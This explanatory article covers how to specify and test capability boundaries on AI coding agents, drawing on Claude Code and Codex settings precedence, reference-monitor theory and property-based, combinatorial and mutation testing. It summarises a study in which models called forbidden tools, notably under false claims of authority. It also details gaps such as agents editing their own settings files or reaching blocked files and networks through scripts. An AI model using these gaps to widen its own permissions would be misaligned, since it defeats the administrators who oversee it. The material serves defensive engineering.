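# Verifying that a software boundary on an AI agent holds: tests, audits and formal proofs

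## What a capability boundary is and who can change it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions such as reading files, running commands, sending messages or calling other services. A capability boundary is a limit, enforced by software, on which actions the agent can carry out. For example, a company might let a coding agent edit one project and run its tests but block its access to passwords and payment systems. Whether the boundary holds depends on the code that checks each action and on who can change the settings that code reads.

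### How a request becomes an action

A language model produces only text. When a coding agent "runs the tests", the model writes a structured request that names a tool, such as a command shell, and supplies its arguments, such as the command. An ordinary program, the agent harness, reads the request, passes it to the tool if it is allowed, and returns the result to the model as text. The tool runs as a process, and the operating system allows or refuses what that process attempts, such as opening a file or connecting to a network address. Any code that allows or refuses an action is an enforcement point, so such an agent has at least two, one in the harness and one in the operating system.

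Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a harness with up to six steps for each request, as Anthropic described them in November 2026 for developers who build on it:

1. Hooks run first. These are small programs that an operator registers to inspect tool calls, and a hook can block a call outright.
2. Deny rules come next. A match refuses the call, even if a hook approved it and even in "bypass" mode, which otherwise skips permission prompts.
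3. Ask rules send a matching call to a callback, a function in the surrounding application that can put the question to a person.
4. The session's permission mode applies. One mode approves file edits inside the working directory, for example.
5. Allow rules approve the calls they match.
6. The callback decides whatever is left.

A call that an earlier step approves never reaches the callback. If a developer puts every check in the callback, calls that a permission mode or an allow rule approves go unchecked.

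The harness also covers only part of an agent's access to files. The University of Vermont tells its Claude Code users that an agent can reach their files through the built-in file tools, which run inside the harness, or through the shell and any process that a shell command starts. A control on one path does not automatically cover the other. Anthropic says that a rule against reading a file applies to the built-in tools and the file commands that Claude Code recognises in a shell command, but not to a script that opens the file itself. To stop the script, the operating system has to block access, usually through a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what any program inside it can reach.

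### Instructions in a prompt and limits in code

An operator could instead rely on a prompt telling the agent not to touch payments. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) measured how often such an instruction fails.

The experiment used a registry of 507 tools in the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents discover and call tools. Each tool was labelled with its domain, such as payments, identity or analytics. Uppala wrote 200 tasks by hand, each meant to get an agent assigned to one domain to use a tool from another. Fifty tasks named the forbidden operation openly, fifty only implied it, fifty included a claim of authority to override the rules, and fifty began with a harmless request that led to a forbidden one. Three models worked through all the tasks under three conditions, with 71 to 182 tools available at a time. In the first, the models received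 the full list of tools and no guidance. In the second, they received the full list and a system prompt that named the permitted tools and forbade the rest. In the third, a proxy, a program between the agent and its tools, removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model received it.

| Model | No guidance | Prompt forbids | Proxy filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
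| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of tasks in which the model called an unauthorised tool. The instruction helped Llama a lot and Qwen only a little. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst on tasks involving claims of authority, calling an unauthorised tool in 96% of them without the instruction and 22% with it.

These rates probably overstate the problem for at least one model, because the set-up forced every model to call a tool on every task. Uppala also ran 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy and let the models decline. With only the prompt to restrain it, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call in 99% of cases. Llama made no call in only 13%, though that figure does not distinguish forbidden calls from useless permitted ones. The study used only one prompt template, and the rates will differ for other models. Operators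 of those models should still face the same problem, because general ability did not predict which of the three models would obey, and a low failure rate on 200 tasks does not guarantee that a model will always obey.

The proxy's 0% follows from its design rather than from the 200 tasks, because a model cannot choose a forbidden tool from a list that omits it. The proxy also checks each call as it arrives, so a model cannot use a forbidden tool by naming one it was never shown. Uppala says that the result holds "by construction", but this depends on several conditions. The service that issues the agents' identity tokens (signed credentials stating each agent's role) must be sound, and nobody may have tampered with the registry. The guarantee does not cover an agent that delegates work to a second agent with wider permissions. The design also requires that the labels be right, since a payments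 tool labelled "analytics" would pass both checks, and that the agent have no route to the tools that avoids the proxy. Unlike a model's future obedience, these are all things an engineer can check.

Anthropic draws the same distinction for its product Claude Code. Instructions in a prompt or a project's guidance file shape what the model tries to do, but they don't change what Claude Code allows it to do.

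### The layers of settings in Claude Code

A limit in code depends on the settings that control it. Claude Code reads settings from five levels, which Anthropic ranked in October 2026. When two levels set the same single-valued option, the higher level's value normally applies.

| Level, highest first | Where it is | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| Managed | Anthropic's admin console, a device-management policy, or a file in a system directory | The organisation's administrators |
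| Command line | Options given at launch, for one session | Whoever starts the session |
| Project local | A personal file inside the project | The user, and Claude Code when the user grants a standing approval |
| Shared project | A file that travels with the project's code | Anyone who can commit to the repository |
| User | A file in the user's home directory | The user, and Claude Code when the user changes certain menu options |

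The managed level is the system layer, which holds settings that only an administrator should be able to change. Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* recommends this level for security policy and compliance. The other four levels make up the user-modifiable layer.

A user's own settings file ranks last, below the file that comes with a repository, so a stranger's project may override the settings of someone who downloads it. Anthropic gives the example of a project file that turns hooks back on after the user has switched them all off in their own file. To limit this, Claude Code applies allow rules from a shared project file only after the user accepts a trust dialog that lists them. Deny and ask rules, which can only restrict, apply at once. Claude Code also prevents a project file from starting the session in bypass mode, although before version 2.1.257 any settings file could do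 so.

Claude Code merges permission rules from all settings levels rather than following the simple ranking. It then applies deny rules first, ask rules second and allow rules last, whichever level they came from. The resulting permissions are the effective policy. A user can thus tighten an administrator's policy, and no lower level of settings can undo a managed denial. But a user can also pre-approve commands that the administrator did not, because the user's allow rules are added to the administrator's. To prevent that, the administrator must turn on a separate lock that makes managed settings the only settings source of permission rules. On a machine with neither managed settings nor a Team or Enterprise login, an installed extension of the type Anthropic calls a "mod" can approve a call even if a deny rule refuses it.

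An agent that can edit its own settings files could widen its permissions during a session. Claude Code's project settings are files in the folder where the agent works, and Anthropic notes that Claude Code reloads them when they change, including permissions, without a restart. Claude Code therefore treats its settings folder as a protected path, and the mode that approves ordinary file edits does not approve writes there. Bypass mode allows these writes without a prompt, which is one reason to follow Anthropic's advice to use it only inside an isolated container or virtual machine.

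Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* lists several weaknesses in even the managed level. A developer with administrator rights on their own laptop can edit the managed file, so device-management software may need to restore it on a schedule. On Windows, one managed source is a part of the registry that the user can write to, though Claude Code uses it only when no higher managed source supplies a policy. Managed settings also apply only to Claude Code, so they don't restrict a developer who calls the same model from another tool.

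An administrator's mistakes can also affect the boundary. If the list of permitted MCP servers is present but wholly invalid, Claude Code treats it as empty and allows no servers (it fails closed). If the minimum-version requirement is malformed, Claude Code ignores it (it fails open) so that a bad update cannot prevent the program from starting.

### Administrator settings in OpenAI Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, divides the administrator's power differently. OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, as it stood in June 2026, distinguishes requirements, which users cannot override, from managed defaults, which set the starting values for a session. Users can change the defaults during a session, but Codex restores them at the next launch. For backwards compatibility, Codex treats two settings in the defaults file as requirements and allows only the values given there: the approval policy,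 which governs when the agent must ask before acting, and the sandbox mode. The user's own configuration and the project's rank below both the requirements and the defaults, and Codex loads a project's file only when the user trusts the project, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*.

Codex requirements can come from OpenAI's cloud service, from device management or from a system file, in that order of priority. Codex combines them field by field, so a lower-priority source can set any field that the higher ones leave unset. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-priority managed source that contains a policy and ignores the rest, apart from certain keys. An administrator who moved the same rules, in the same arrangement of files, from one product to the other could therefore end up with a different effective policy.

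Command rules in the requirements file can require a prompt or forbid a command, but they cannot allow one, so an error in a rule may leave a gap in the restrictions but cannot grant permission. A greater weakness is that the requirements may not reach the machine. OpenAI describes the cloud-managed requirements as applying on a "best-effort basis". If the machine has no valid cached copy and cannot fetch a new one, Codex runs without that layer. Claude Code has an optional managed setting that prevents the command-line program from starting until a fresh copy arrives, but this also stops work whenever the fetch fails.

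### The reference monitor and the trusted base

Computer security specialists faced this problem long before language models existed. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the conclusions of a panel that had to assume a malicious user could have legitimate access to the machine and write and run programs on it. A coding agent has much the same access, whatever its intentions.

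The panel proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for any implementation.

The check must always be invoked. Anderson reasoned that any programs that run without it become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other requirements themselves. This condition is usually called complete mediation, a term from a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. The web page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* quotes it as "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Rules that match the text of a shell command don't meet this condition, because the processes that a command starts can open files without the harness checking them. Anthropic acknowledges that a deny rule for a shell command "isn't a security boundary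 around the program".

An AI agent must not be able to tamper with the enforcement point's code or its settings. If the agent can rewrite the settings file, it can defeat the check without changing the code.

It must also be small enough to analyze and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that the first two requirements hold. Anderson judged GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too large. This requirement is also hard for coding harnesses to meet. To decide whether a rule matches a shell command, Claude Code has to split compound commands, strip wrappers and follow symbolic links, and each step can contain errors. Uppala's proxy does a simpler check, comparing only an agent's role with a tool's label.

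The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the boundary to hold. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* reproduces the official US definition, which covers the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. For an agent, it makes sense to count the people and delivery channels as well. The trusted base of Uppala's proxy includes the token issuer, the registry with its labels, and the policy file. Under a managed Claude Code policy, it includes the harness, the operating system, the channel that delivers the settings, and anyone with administrator rights on the machine. "Trusted" here means only that the boundary fails if the component fails, not that the component is reliable.

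The model belongs on that list whenever a prompt is the only restraint, and the main benefit of a limit in code is that it removes the model from the list. Some newer features put a model back on it. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model reviews actions in place of the user, so the boundary again depends on a model's judgement for any action that no fixed rule or sandbox would stop.

Anderson's panel was sceptical of the "tiger teams" that tested systems by trying to break in. A successful attack revealed a flaw, but a failed one left the system's security unknown. Engineers who want to know more can use three kinds of evidence. Tests run the system on chosen cases and compare what it does with what it should do. Auditors inspect the code and settings, along with the list of people who can change them, for errors that no test triggered. Proofs cover every case of a mathematical model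 of the system, but they apply to the real system only as far as the model matches it.

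## Stating exactly what the boundary must guarantee

Tests, audits and proofs all compare a system with a specification, a precise statement of what the system must guarantee. "The user cannot override the administrator" is too vague to serve as one, because software can satisfy one reading of it and fail another. It could mean that users cannot lift the administrator's prohibitions, that they cannot add permissions of their own, or that they cannot edit the administrator's file.

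### Five actions under three merge rules

Suppose an agent can attempt five actions: reading a file, running the tests, writing a file, deleting a file and connecting to the network. The system layer, M, allows reading files and running the tests, denies network access, and has no rule for writing or deleting files. The user layer, U, allows writing files and network access. The harness refuses any action that no rule allows.

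Let Permit(P) stand for the set of actions that a policy P lets through, so that Permit(M) = {read, test}. The merge code combines the two layers into the effective policy, E(M, U), and the result depends on the merge rule:

- If the last layer wins, the harness reads M and then U, and a later rule replaces an earlier one about the same action. U's allowance for network replaces M's denial, and U's allowance for write stands because M has no rule there.
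- If denials win, the harness pools the allowances of both layers and then removes anything that either layer denies. Network drops out, but write stays.
- Under intersection, the harness permits only what both layers allow. M and U have no allowed action in common, so nothing remains.

Under the weak property, the effective policy never permits an action that M denies, whatever U contains. Under the strong property, no user layer can add an action to those that M permits by itself, so Permit(E(M, U)) ⊆ Permit(M) for every U.

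| Merge rule | Permitted actions | Weak property | Strong property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer wins | read, test, write, network | Fails (network) | Fails (write, network) |
| Denials win | read, test, write | Holds | Fails (write) |
| Intersection | none | Holds | Holds |

Both properties must hold for every possible U. One counterexample is enough to refute a property, but the passes in the table need an argument because a single passing example doesn't prove one. The denials-win rule pools the allowances and then removes every action M denies, so no U can restore those actions. An intersection with Permit(M) cannot contain anything outside Permit(M). This example is small enough that a test could also try every user layer, since U can allow, deny or omit each of five actions, with 3⁵ = 243 combinations in all.

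The two properties differ only over actions for which M has no rule. Claude Code's permission rules follow denials-win by default, so between settings files they meet the weak property and fail the strong one. An administrator could meet the strong property by also denying write and delete, but in a real system that means listing every unwanted action in advance. A blanket denial with a few exceptions won't work in Claude Code because, according to Anthropic, "An allow rule can't carve an exception out of a deny rule." One pattern can deny every MCP tool, but that blocks the useful ones too.

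Intersection meets both properties here by making the agent useless. The specification must therefore also require that whatever M allows and U does not deny stays available. The intersection rule meets this requirement if the harness treats a missing rule in U as no objection, so that U can only remove permissions. The agent then keeps read and test. Claude Code's lock on managed permission rules produces the same set, but Anthropic's documentation says the lock also discards users' deny rules, so a cautious user can no longer add denials.

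### What counts as permitted

The example has two outcomes, but Claude Code has three, because a rule can also make the harness ask a person for approval. "Permitted" could then mean either that an action can run at all or that it can run without approval.

When the question is whether an action can run at all, a missing rule does not count as a refusal, because Claude Code will usually prompt for a write that M does not mention, and the user can say yes. An administrator could set the default permission mode to one that denies such calls instead of prompting, but a command-line option can change the mode for a session, so a deny rule is more reliable.

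If it means running without approval, the designer can rank the outcomes from least to most permissive as deny, ask and allow, and require that the effective outcome for each action be no more permissive than M's. Claude Code's ordering of rules mostly achieves this where M has a matching rule, since a user's allow rule does not outrank a managed ask rule. But when the sandbox is on with its default options, sandboxed shell commands run without a prompt even if a rule requires one for every use of the shell. Anthropic treats the sandbox as a substitute for that prompt, which is reasonable, but an administrator who wrote the rule to see each command no longer gets what they specified. Narrower ask rules, such as one for pushing code to a remote repository, still produce a prompt.

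M's file alone also doesn't determine Permit(M). Claude Code normally runs a built-in set of read-only shell commands without a prompt in every mode, unless an ask or deny rule covers them. It is safer to define Permit(M) as whatever the harness permits when M is the only layer in force.

### Exceptions that let the stricter value win

Managed settings normally override all others in Claude Code, but Anthropic lists eleven settings for which a stricter value from a lower level still applies. For example, if the administrator lets file tools read outside the working directories and a user blocks such reads, Claude Code blocks them. The user has overridden the administrator, but the set of permitted actions has shrunk, so the strong property holds. Someone who tested the product against the rule "managed values always win" would report failures in cases where the agent gained no new permissions.

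One of the eleven settings caps how much reasoning effort the model can use. The lowest cap from any level applies, according to Anthropic's *settings reference*. A cap of "medium" permits low and medium effort, and "high" permits those two and high, so taking the lowest cap is the same as taking the intersection of the sets of permitted efforts. Another setting governs messages from other sessions. Its values, from least to most strict, are accept, hold and refuse. A project file can make this setting stricter but not looser.

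The strong property does not specify who may tighten the boundary. Even if a stranger's repository can only restrict an agent, it can still stop the agent from doing useful work. For four of the eleven settings, Claude Code accepts the restrictive value from the user but ignores it in a shared project file.

The designer has to judge how strict a setting is by what it lets the agent do, since its name can mislead. For example, disabling a hook that blocks calls gives the agent more freedom, even though it sounds like a restriction because less code runs.

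Some of Claude Code's other merge rules do let a lower level widen access:

- An application that runs Claude Code inside itself can, in one configuration, replace the administrator's choice of models and even the list of permitted models. If users can choose that application, it belongs to the user-modifiable layer, and the strong property fails for models.
- An administrator can choose to merge settings supplied by such an application. In June 2026 Anthropic described a filter that lets these settings tighten the policy but not loosen it. By August, Anthropic was warning of a gap: the application's allow rules and sandbox allowlists still apply unless the administrator also turns on the managed-only locks.
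- In the sandbox's file settings, as documented in June, a path on the readable list takes precedence over the unreadable list, and both lists merge across all levels. A user's entry could therefore reopen a path that the administrator had closed to sandboxed commands, which violates even the weak property. A managed lock prevents this. For network domains the priority is reversed, and denials win.
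- Hooks that call a web address can include environment variables, which may hold credentials. Claude Code intersects each hook's list of variables with a general list, but it builds the general list by merging all levels. A hook cannot exceed the ceiling, but a user can raise it.

A single product can thus use several merge rules, and the specification has to give the intended property for each kind of setting.

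### Integrity and complete mediation

A correct merge applies whatever M contains. Under denials-win, the agent in the example can write files. If the file that stores M is among them, the agent could change M, and the merge code would correctly apply the altered version. Both properties would still hold for the file's new contents, but the administrator's actual policy would no longer apply.

The specification must therefore require that no permitted action or sequence of permitted actions can alter M, the merge code, or the files they load from. This integrity property is an invariant, a condition that must be true in every state the system can reach.

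The list of things to protect can be longer than it looks. Anthropic's Claude Code lets an administrator name a helper program that computes the managed settings at startup. The program's output becomes the only managed policy for the session, apart from one startup check, so the integrity property has to cover the program and any data it reads. On Linux, Claude Code builds its sandbox with a separate program, bubblewrap, which it finds through the system's search path unless a managed setting gives the location. It ignores that setting in user and project files. If the administrator has not set the location, the search path needs protection too.

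A design may also be unable to provide an absolute guarantee. For example, Claude Code keeps a local copy of server-delivered settings and normally checks for a new version every hour. A developer's edit to the copy lasts until the next successful fetch, so "nobody can change M" is false. "An unauthorised change disappears at the next successful fetch" may be true, and an engineer can test it. The same delay applies to the administrator's changes, so the specification should state which version of M it refers to and how old that version may be.

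The strong property reduces the number of files that need this protection. Because it holds for every U, an agent that edits the user's settings still cannot take an action outside Permit(M). Under denials-win, the user's files also need protection, because an agent that can write to them could approve every action for which M has no rule.

Complete mediation is also a separate requirement. The denials-win rule leaves the agent with permission to read, test and write, but not to delete files or use the network. Without a sandbox, the agent could still do either by writing a test that deletes a file or opens a connection, and then running it. This would satisfy a specification that covers only tool calls, but violate one that forbids any process started by the agent from deleting files or reaching the network.

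Mediation also fails if the enforcement point does not recognise an action under another name. Cowork, a feature of Anthropic's desktop app that runs on Claude Code, sends shell commands through a differently named tool. Anthropic says that a rule denying the whole shell tool covers both names, but a rule allowing the usual tool never applies to Cowork's. A mismatch in names therefore leads to a refusal or a permission prompt.

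### Whether a permission can ever leak

Permissions can also change while an agent works. When a user answers a prompt with "don't ask again", Claude Code may save a new allow rule. An agent may start other agents and pass some of its access to them. Even if each step is legitimate, the sequence can leave an agent with a permission it should never have had.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied this problem with an access matrix. The matrix has a row for each subject, such as a process, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. A fixed set of commands changes the matrix. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then carries out a series of simple operations, each of which adds or deletes a right or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, one command adds "read" to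 a friend's cell for a file if the person issuing the command owns the file.

A right leaks if a command adds it to a cell that did not contain it. The starting matrix is safe for that right if no sequence of commands can produce a leak. Because an owner can always give rights away, Harrison and colleagues advised removing trusted subjects from the matrix before checking whether it is safe. An engineer checking an agent's boundary must also choose which subjects to remove. The engineer removes only the administrator to learn whether users can override the administrator, and also removes the user to learn whether the agent can escape by itself, because the user might otherwise approve anything.

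They proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every protection system. To do this, they built a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer with an endless tape, out of permissions. Each cell of the tape is a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. The symbol in a cell is a right that the subject has to itself. Another right marks the position of the machine's head and its current state. Commands change these rights to match each step of the machine, and create a new subject when the head moves past the end of the tape. The right that represents the machine's final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can decide whether every Turing machine will do so, so none can decide safety for every protection system. Even for some fixed sets of commands, no algorithm can decide safety for every starting matrix.

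People can still prove that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compared the problem with ambiguity in programming language grammars, which no algorithm can detect in general, although people have proved particular grammars unambiguous. The theorem rules out an algorithm that can check every system, so designers should choose a permission system simple enough to analyse.

Researchers have mapped some of these simpler systems:

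- If each command performs only one operation, safety is decidable. A command cannot then create an object and give someone rights to it in the same step, which limits how long the shortest leak can be. Harrison and colleagues considered this class too restricted to be realistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found an error in the proof of how hard this case is and corrected it.
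- If no command can create anything, safety is again decidable, but it is complete for polynomial space, which probably means that the worst cases take exponential time. Limiting the number of objects therefore doesn't make the check practical by itself.
- If rights can only accumulate and nothing can remove them, safety is still undecidable in general, as Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* notes.
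- Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a specific system in 1976 for which the time needed to decide safety grows only in proportion to the system's size, according to the textbook chapter *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*.
- Sandhu's papers of 1988 and 1992, which the reading list *The safety problem in access control* recommends, developed richer models. The 1988 paper analysed "acyclic attenuating" schemes, which restrict what subjects can create and the rights that new subjects receive.

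For a capability boundary, a fixed ceiling avoids most of the difficulty. If M cannot change during a session, the merge meets the strong property, and each new agent receives only permissions that its creator has and M permits, then no agent can exceed Permit(M), however many agents there are and however often users edit their settings. An engineer can check each kind of step once instead of searching through sequences of steps. If saved approvals can add permissions that M did not grant, as they can under Claude Code's default merge, the engineer must again work out where a sequence of changes might lead.

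### What a monitor can enforce

Some requirements cannot be enforced by any enforcement point that only watches actions as they happen. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies mechanisms, such as reference monitors and firewalls, that observe a program's steps and stop it before it violates a policy. It excludes tools that analyse the program's code in advance, because they have information about what the program might do later.

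Schneider showed that a monitor of this kind can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions. The monitor must be able to judge each run without comparing it with other possible runs. Once a run has broken the policy, nothing later can repair it. And every violation must show up after a finite number of steps. Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, and they require that some specified bad thing never happens.

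Access control qualifies, since a run breaks the policy at the moment the program attempts a forbidden operation. A rule can also depend on what the program has already done. In one of Schneider's examples, a program may send messages only until it reads a file. A monitor can enforce this by remembering whether the program has read a file yet. A plain list of allowed and denied actions cannot express the rule, because sending is allowed before the read and forbidden after it.

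"Nobody waits more than ten seconds" is a safety property because a run has clearly broken it after ten seconds, whereas "nobody is locked out forever" is not, because access might always come later. But a monitor that can only stop a program cannot make a slow service respond in time. Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's analysis by separating the actions a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. A designer should make the same distinction for an agent's actions, because an enforcement point that only records a connection does not enforce a rule against it.

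Schneider also showed that monitors running together enforce all of their policies. An action goes ahead only if every monitor allows it, so separate enforcement points permit only the intersection of what their policies allow, whatever rule the merge code uses for settings. A designer can therefore add a second check that reads only M. If a bug in the merge code lets write permission into the effective policy, the second check still refuses writes, and the strong property holds.

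The benefit is smaller when the monitors share their inputs. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code adds paths from file-editing allow rules to the sandbox's list of writable paths. One mistaken rule can therefore widen access at both the harness and the sandbox.

### Secrets and information flow

An administrator may want to guarantee that nothing the agent sends reveals a password. This is an information-flow requirement, and no single run can show that it has been violated. Suppose the agent reads a configuration file containing a password and then sends the number 7 to a permitted address. Whether the 7 reveals anything about the password depends on what the agent would have sent if the password had been different.

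An engineer would have to compare at least two runs with different passwords and everything else the same. If the messages differ, the password influenced them. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the engineer would also need to fix the random choices or compare many runs with each password.

Computer scientists call such a requirement a hyperproperty because it applies to the whole set of possible runs. Removing possible runs never breaks a safety property, but Schneider pointed out that it can break an information-flow policy. Suppose a program holds a secret digit and sends another digit chosen at random. All 100 combinations can occur, so the message reveals nothing. If a filter then blocks every run in which the digits differ, the message reveals the secret, even though each remaining run was possible before. An administrator who adds a denial therefore cannot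 break the strong property, but must check an information-flow guarantee again.

Verification tools can handle some of these requirements. Self-composition treats two copies of a system as a single larger system, so "the copies always send the same messages" becomes an ordinary property of the larger system. In *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)*, Schneider described using this method with existing tools for checking high-level designs. In *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues instead proposed two logics that can refer to several runs at once, and built a prototype checker for part of one of them. Both approaches need a mathematical description of the system, which is much easier to write for a harness than for a language model.

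A monitor has to enforce something stricter than the requirement. It could stop the agent from opening the password file, or block all outgoing messages once the agent has opened it. The second rule would also block harmless messages, including the message "7" if it was unrelated to the password. But a monitor can enforce either rule, and a single run is enough to show that a rule has been broken.

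## Unit tests and generated tests of layered settings

To test the merge rule, an engineer supplies an administrator's layer, M, and a user's layer, U, and checks which actions the agent can carry out. The engineer has to choose inputs that would expose a fault and work out the expected answers independently of the code under test.

### Five tests to start with

Suppose again that M allows reading files and running tests and denies network access, that U allows writing files and network access, and that denials win. An engineer would probably begin with five unit tests, small tests that each check one behaviour:

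1. The agent reads a file, and the harness must permit it. Without this test, a harness that refused everything would pass.
2. The agent opens a network connection, and the harness must refuse, because U's allowance does not lift M's denial.
3. M's file is malformed.
4. M's file is missing.
5. M's file changes during a session.

The merge rule determines the first two answers, but someone has to decide the other three. Claude Code's documentation shows how much detail those decisions require.

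Anthropic says that a managed settings file contributes no settings if it is not valid JSON. Claude Code reports the error and reads the other sources as usual, so if that file was the only managed source, one missing comma removes the administrator's entire policy. If the JSON in the managed file is valid but one entry is wrong, Claude Code skips the entry, or drops the setting that contains it, and enforces the rest. When a helper program supplies the policy, Claude Code does not start if it finds an error it cannot repair. If a user's own file is not valid JSON, Claude Code rejects the whole file, including any denials in it. Malformed files therefore need a separate test for each source and each kind of error, because the correct result depends on both.

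If the managed file is missing, Claude Code moves on to the next managed source, so the expected test result depends on what else the administrator has deployed. Claude Code reloads a managed file when it changes, but it checks a device-management policy only every 30 minutes and reads the minimum-version requirement only when a session starts. A test that edits the policy and checks for the effect ten seconds later could therefore pass with one delivery method and fail with another, even though both work as documented.

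An administrator can also split the managed policy across several files, which Claude Code merges in alphabetical order. It combines lists, but when a setting takes a single value, the value in the later file replaces the earlier one. In plain alphabetical order "10" comes before "9", so a file whose name starts with 9 would override one that starts with 10. An administrator who numbers files this way should test a setting that appears in both.

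### Counting the cases

Each of the two layers, M and U, can allow, deny or omit each of the five actions, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. At a thousand per second, a computer can test them all in a minute. With fifty actions there are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, combinations, and testing them all at a billion per second would take more than 10³¹ years.

*Scalable and Effective Test Generation for Role Based Access Control Systems* (Masood, Bhatti and colleagues, 2009) reports the same growth for policies that grant permissions to roles such as "manager". One of the paper's methods produced a test suite that was very good at finding faults but "astronomically large". The researchers tried to shrink it with six rules of thumb and, separately, by choosing random paths through a model of the policy.

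A better way out is available if the code decides each action separately and treats all actions alike. The answer for an action then depends only on M's rule and U's rule for it, which leaves nine cases however many actions there are:

| M's rule | U allows | U denies | U has no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Permit | Refuse | Permit |
| Deny | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| None | Permit | Refuse | Refuse |

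The middle row shows the weak property, that U can never lift M's denial. The strong property, that U can never add an action, fails in the bottom-left cell.

These nine tests are enough only if the code satisfies the independence assumption, which wildcards break. If each layer can also contain a rule for "every MCP tool", four rules apply to a single tool, an exact one and a wildcard in each layer, and the nine cases become 3⁴ = 81. The nine tests would not catch a bug that lets a user's exact allowance override an administrator's wildcard denial, because they use only exact names. Claude Code's lock on managed permission rules also breaks the independence, since one setting changes the answers for every action. With the lock on, two cells of the table change, because the user's denial no longer removes an action that M allows and the user's allowance no longer adds one that M omits.

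The engineer can check the assumption on a small scale by running all 59,049 combinations for five actions and comparing every answer with the table. This would reveal a case where a rule about one action affects another, unless the case appears only with a sixth action or a wildcard.

### Combinatorial testing

Combinatorial testing assumes that most faults depend on only a few settings at a time. The engineer lists the settings and their possible values, then chooses how many settings to test in combination, most often two. For two, a tool builds a small set of tests in which every combination of values for any two settings appears at least once.

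The ten settings in the example form 45 pairs, and each pair can take nine combinations of values, so there are 405 combinations to cover. One test covers 45 of them, so at least nine tests are needed, and about fifteen are enough. Because M's rule and U's rule for an action form one of the pairs, these tests cover all nine cells of the table for every action.

The tests could still miss the wildcard bug, which appears only when at least two rules have particular values and no other rule hides it. To be sure of testing every combination of values for any four rules, the engineer has to request four-way coverage, which takes at least 81 tests. That is still far fewer than 59,049, but the engineer has to know that four is the right number.

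### Property-based testing

In property-based testing, the engineer writes down a condition that must hold for every input and lets a tool generate the inputs. For the strong property, the process is as follows:

1. A generator creates a random M and a random U.
2. The harness computes the effective policy from M and U together, and then from M alone.
3. The test fails if the first policy permits any action that the second does not.
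4. After a failure, the tool removes rules one at a time for as long as the test keeps failing, and reports the smallest example it finds.

If the harness uses denials-win, this test fails almost at once, because the strong property is violated whenever U allows an action for which M has no rule. With five actions and each rule chosen at random, that happens in about 45% of trials. The tool would then probably reduce the example to an empty M and a U whose only rule allows one action, which makes the cause easy to see.

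Under denials-win, adding a denial to either layer must never permit a new action, and reordering the rules within a layer must not change which actions are permitted. The engineer can check both conditions without knowing the right answer for any particular M and U.

The results depend heavily on the generator. If each of two layers has one rule, for an action drawn at random from a thousand names, both rules will apply to the same action in only one trial in a thousand, and nearly every trial will pass without testing a conflict. Random inputs also rarely expose faults that need a rare combination of settings. A fault that needs particular values of twenty settings turns up about once in 3.5 billion trials.

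*How We Built Cedar* (2024), an account of developing an open-source language for access policies, describes a related way to get the expected answers. It reports that the developers wrote a short, readable model of the language alongside the production code, ran both on the same random inputs and looked for differences. They designed the generators to give a balanced spread of inputs and to reach most of the code, and the comparison exposed subtle bugs before release. The same method could work for merged settings, because a few lines of code can express the nine-case table, while the production code also has to handle files, patterns and errors. However, if the same person wrote both versions from the same misunderstanding, both would give the same wrong answer.

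### Fuzzing

Fuzzing runs a program on a very large number of random or damaged inputs to see whether it crashes. Many fuzzers start with valid files and change a few bytes at a time. If a changed file makes the program run code that earlier files didn't, the fuzzer keeps it as a starting point for further changes. Fuzzing suits the part of a harness that reads settings files, because the third of the five starting tests covers only a few of the ways a file can be malformed.

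A harness that wrongly permits an action doesn't crash, so the fuzzer also needs a property to check. The engineer might require that damage to the administrator's file never adds a permitted action. The test must compare the result with the undamaged file's policy. If the test took Permit(M) from the damaged file, a missing comma could delete every denial and the test would still pass, because nothing in that file would forbid the newly permitted actions. Claude Code's documented treatment of invalid JSON would fail this test whenever the file was the only source of a denial. That would be a deliberate design choice rather than a bug, but an administrator would want to know about it.

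### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects faults. A tool makes a small change to the code or the policy, such as reversing a condition, and runs the test suite on the changed version, called a mutant. If at least one test fails, the suite has "killed" the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills. Many researchers exclude equivalent mutants from the score because they behave like the original, so no test could kill them.

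With only the first two of the five starting tests, a mutant that replaces denials-win with last-layer-wins fails the network test and is killed. A second mutant, which ignores denials in U and applies only those in M, passes both tests and survives because the example's U contains no denials. The engineer therefore needs to add a test in which M allows an action, U denies it, and the harness must refuse. A third mutant, which reads U's allowances before M's, is equivalent to the original because the pooled list is the same in either order.

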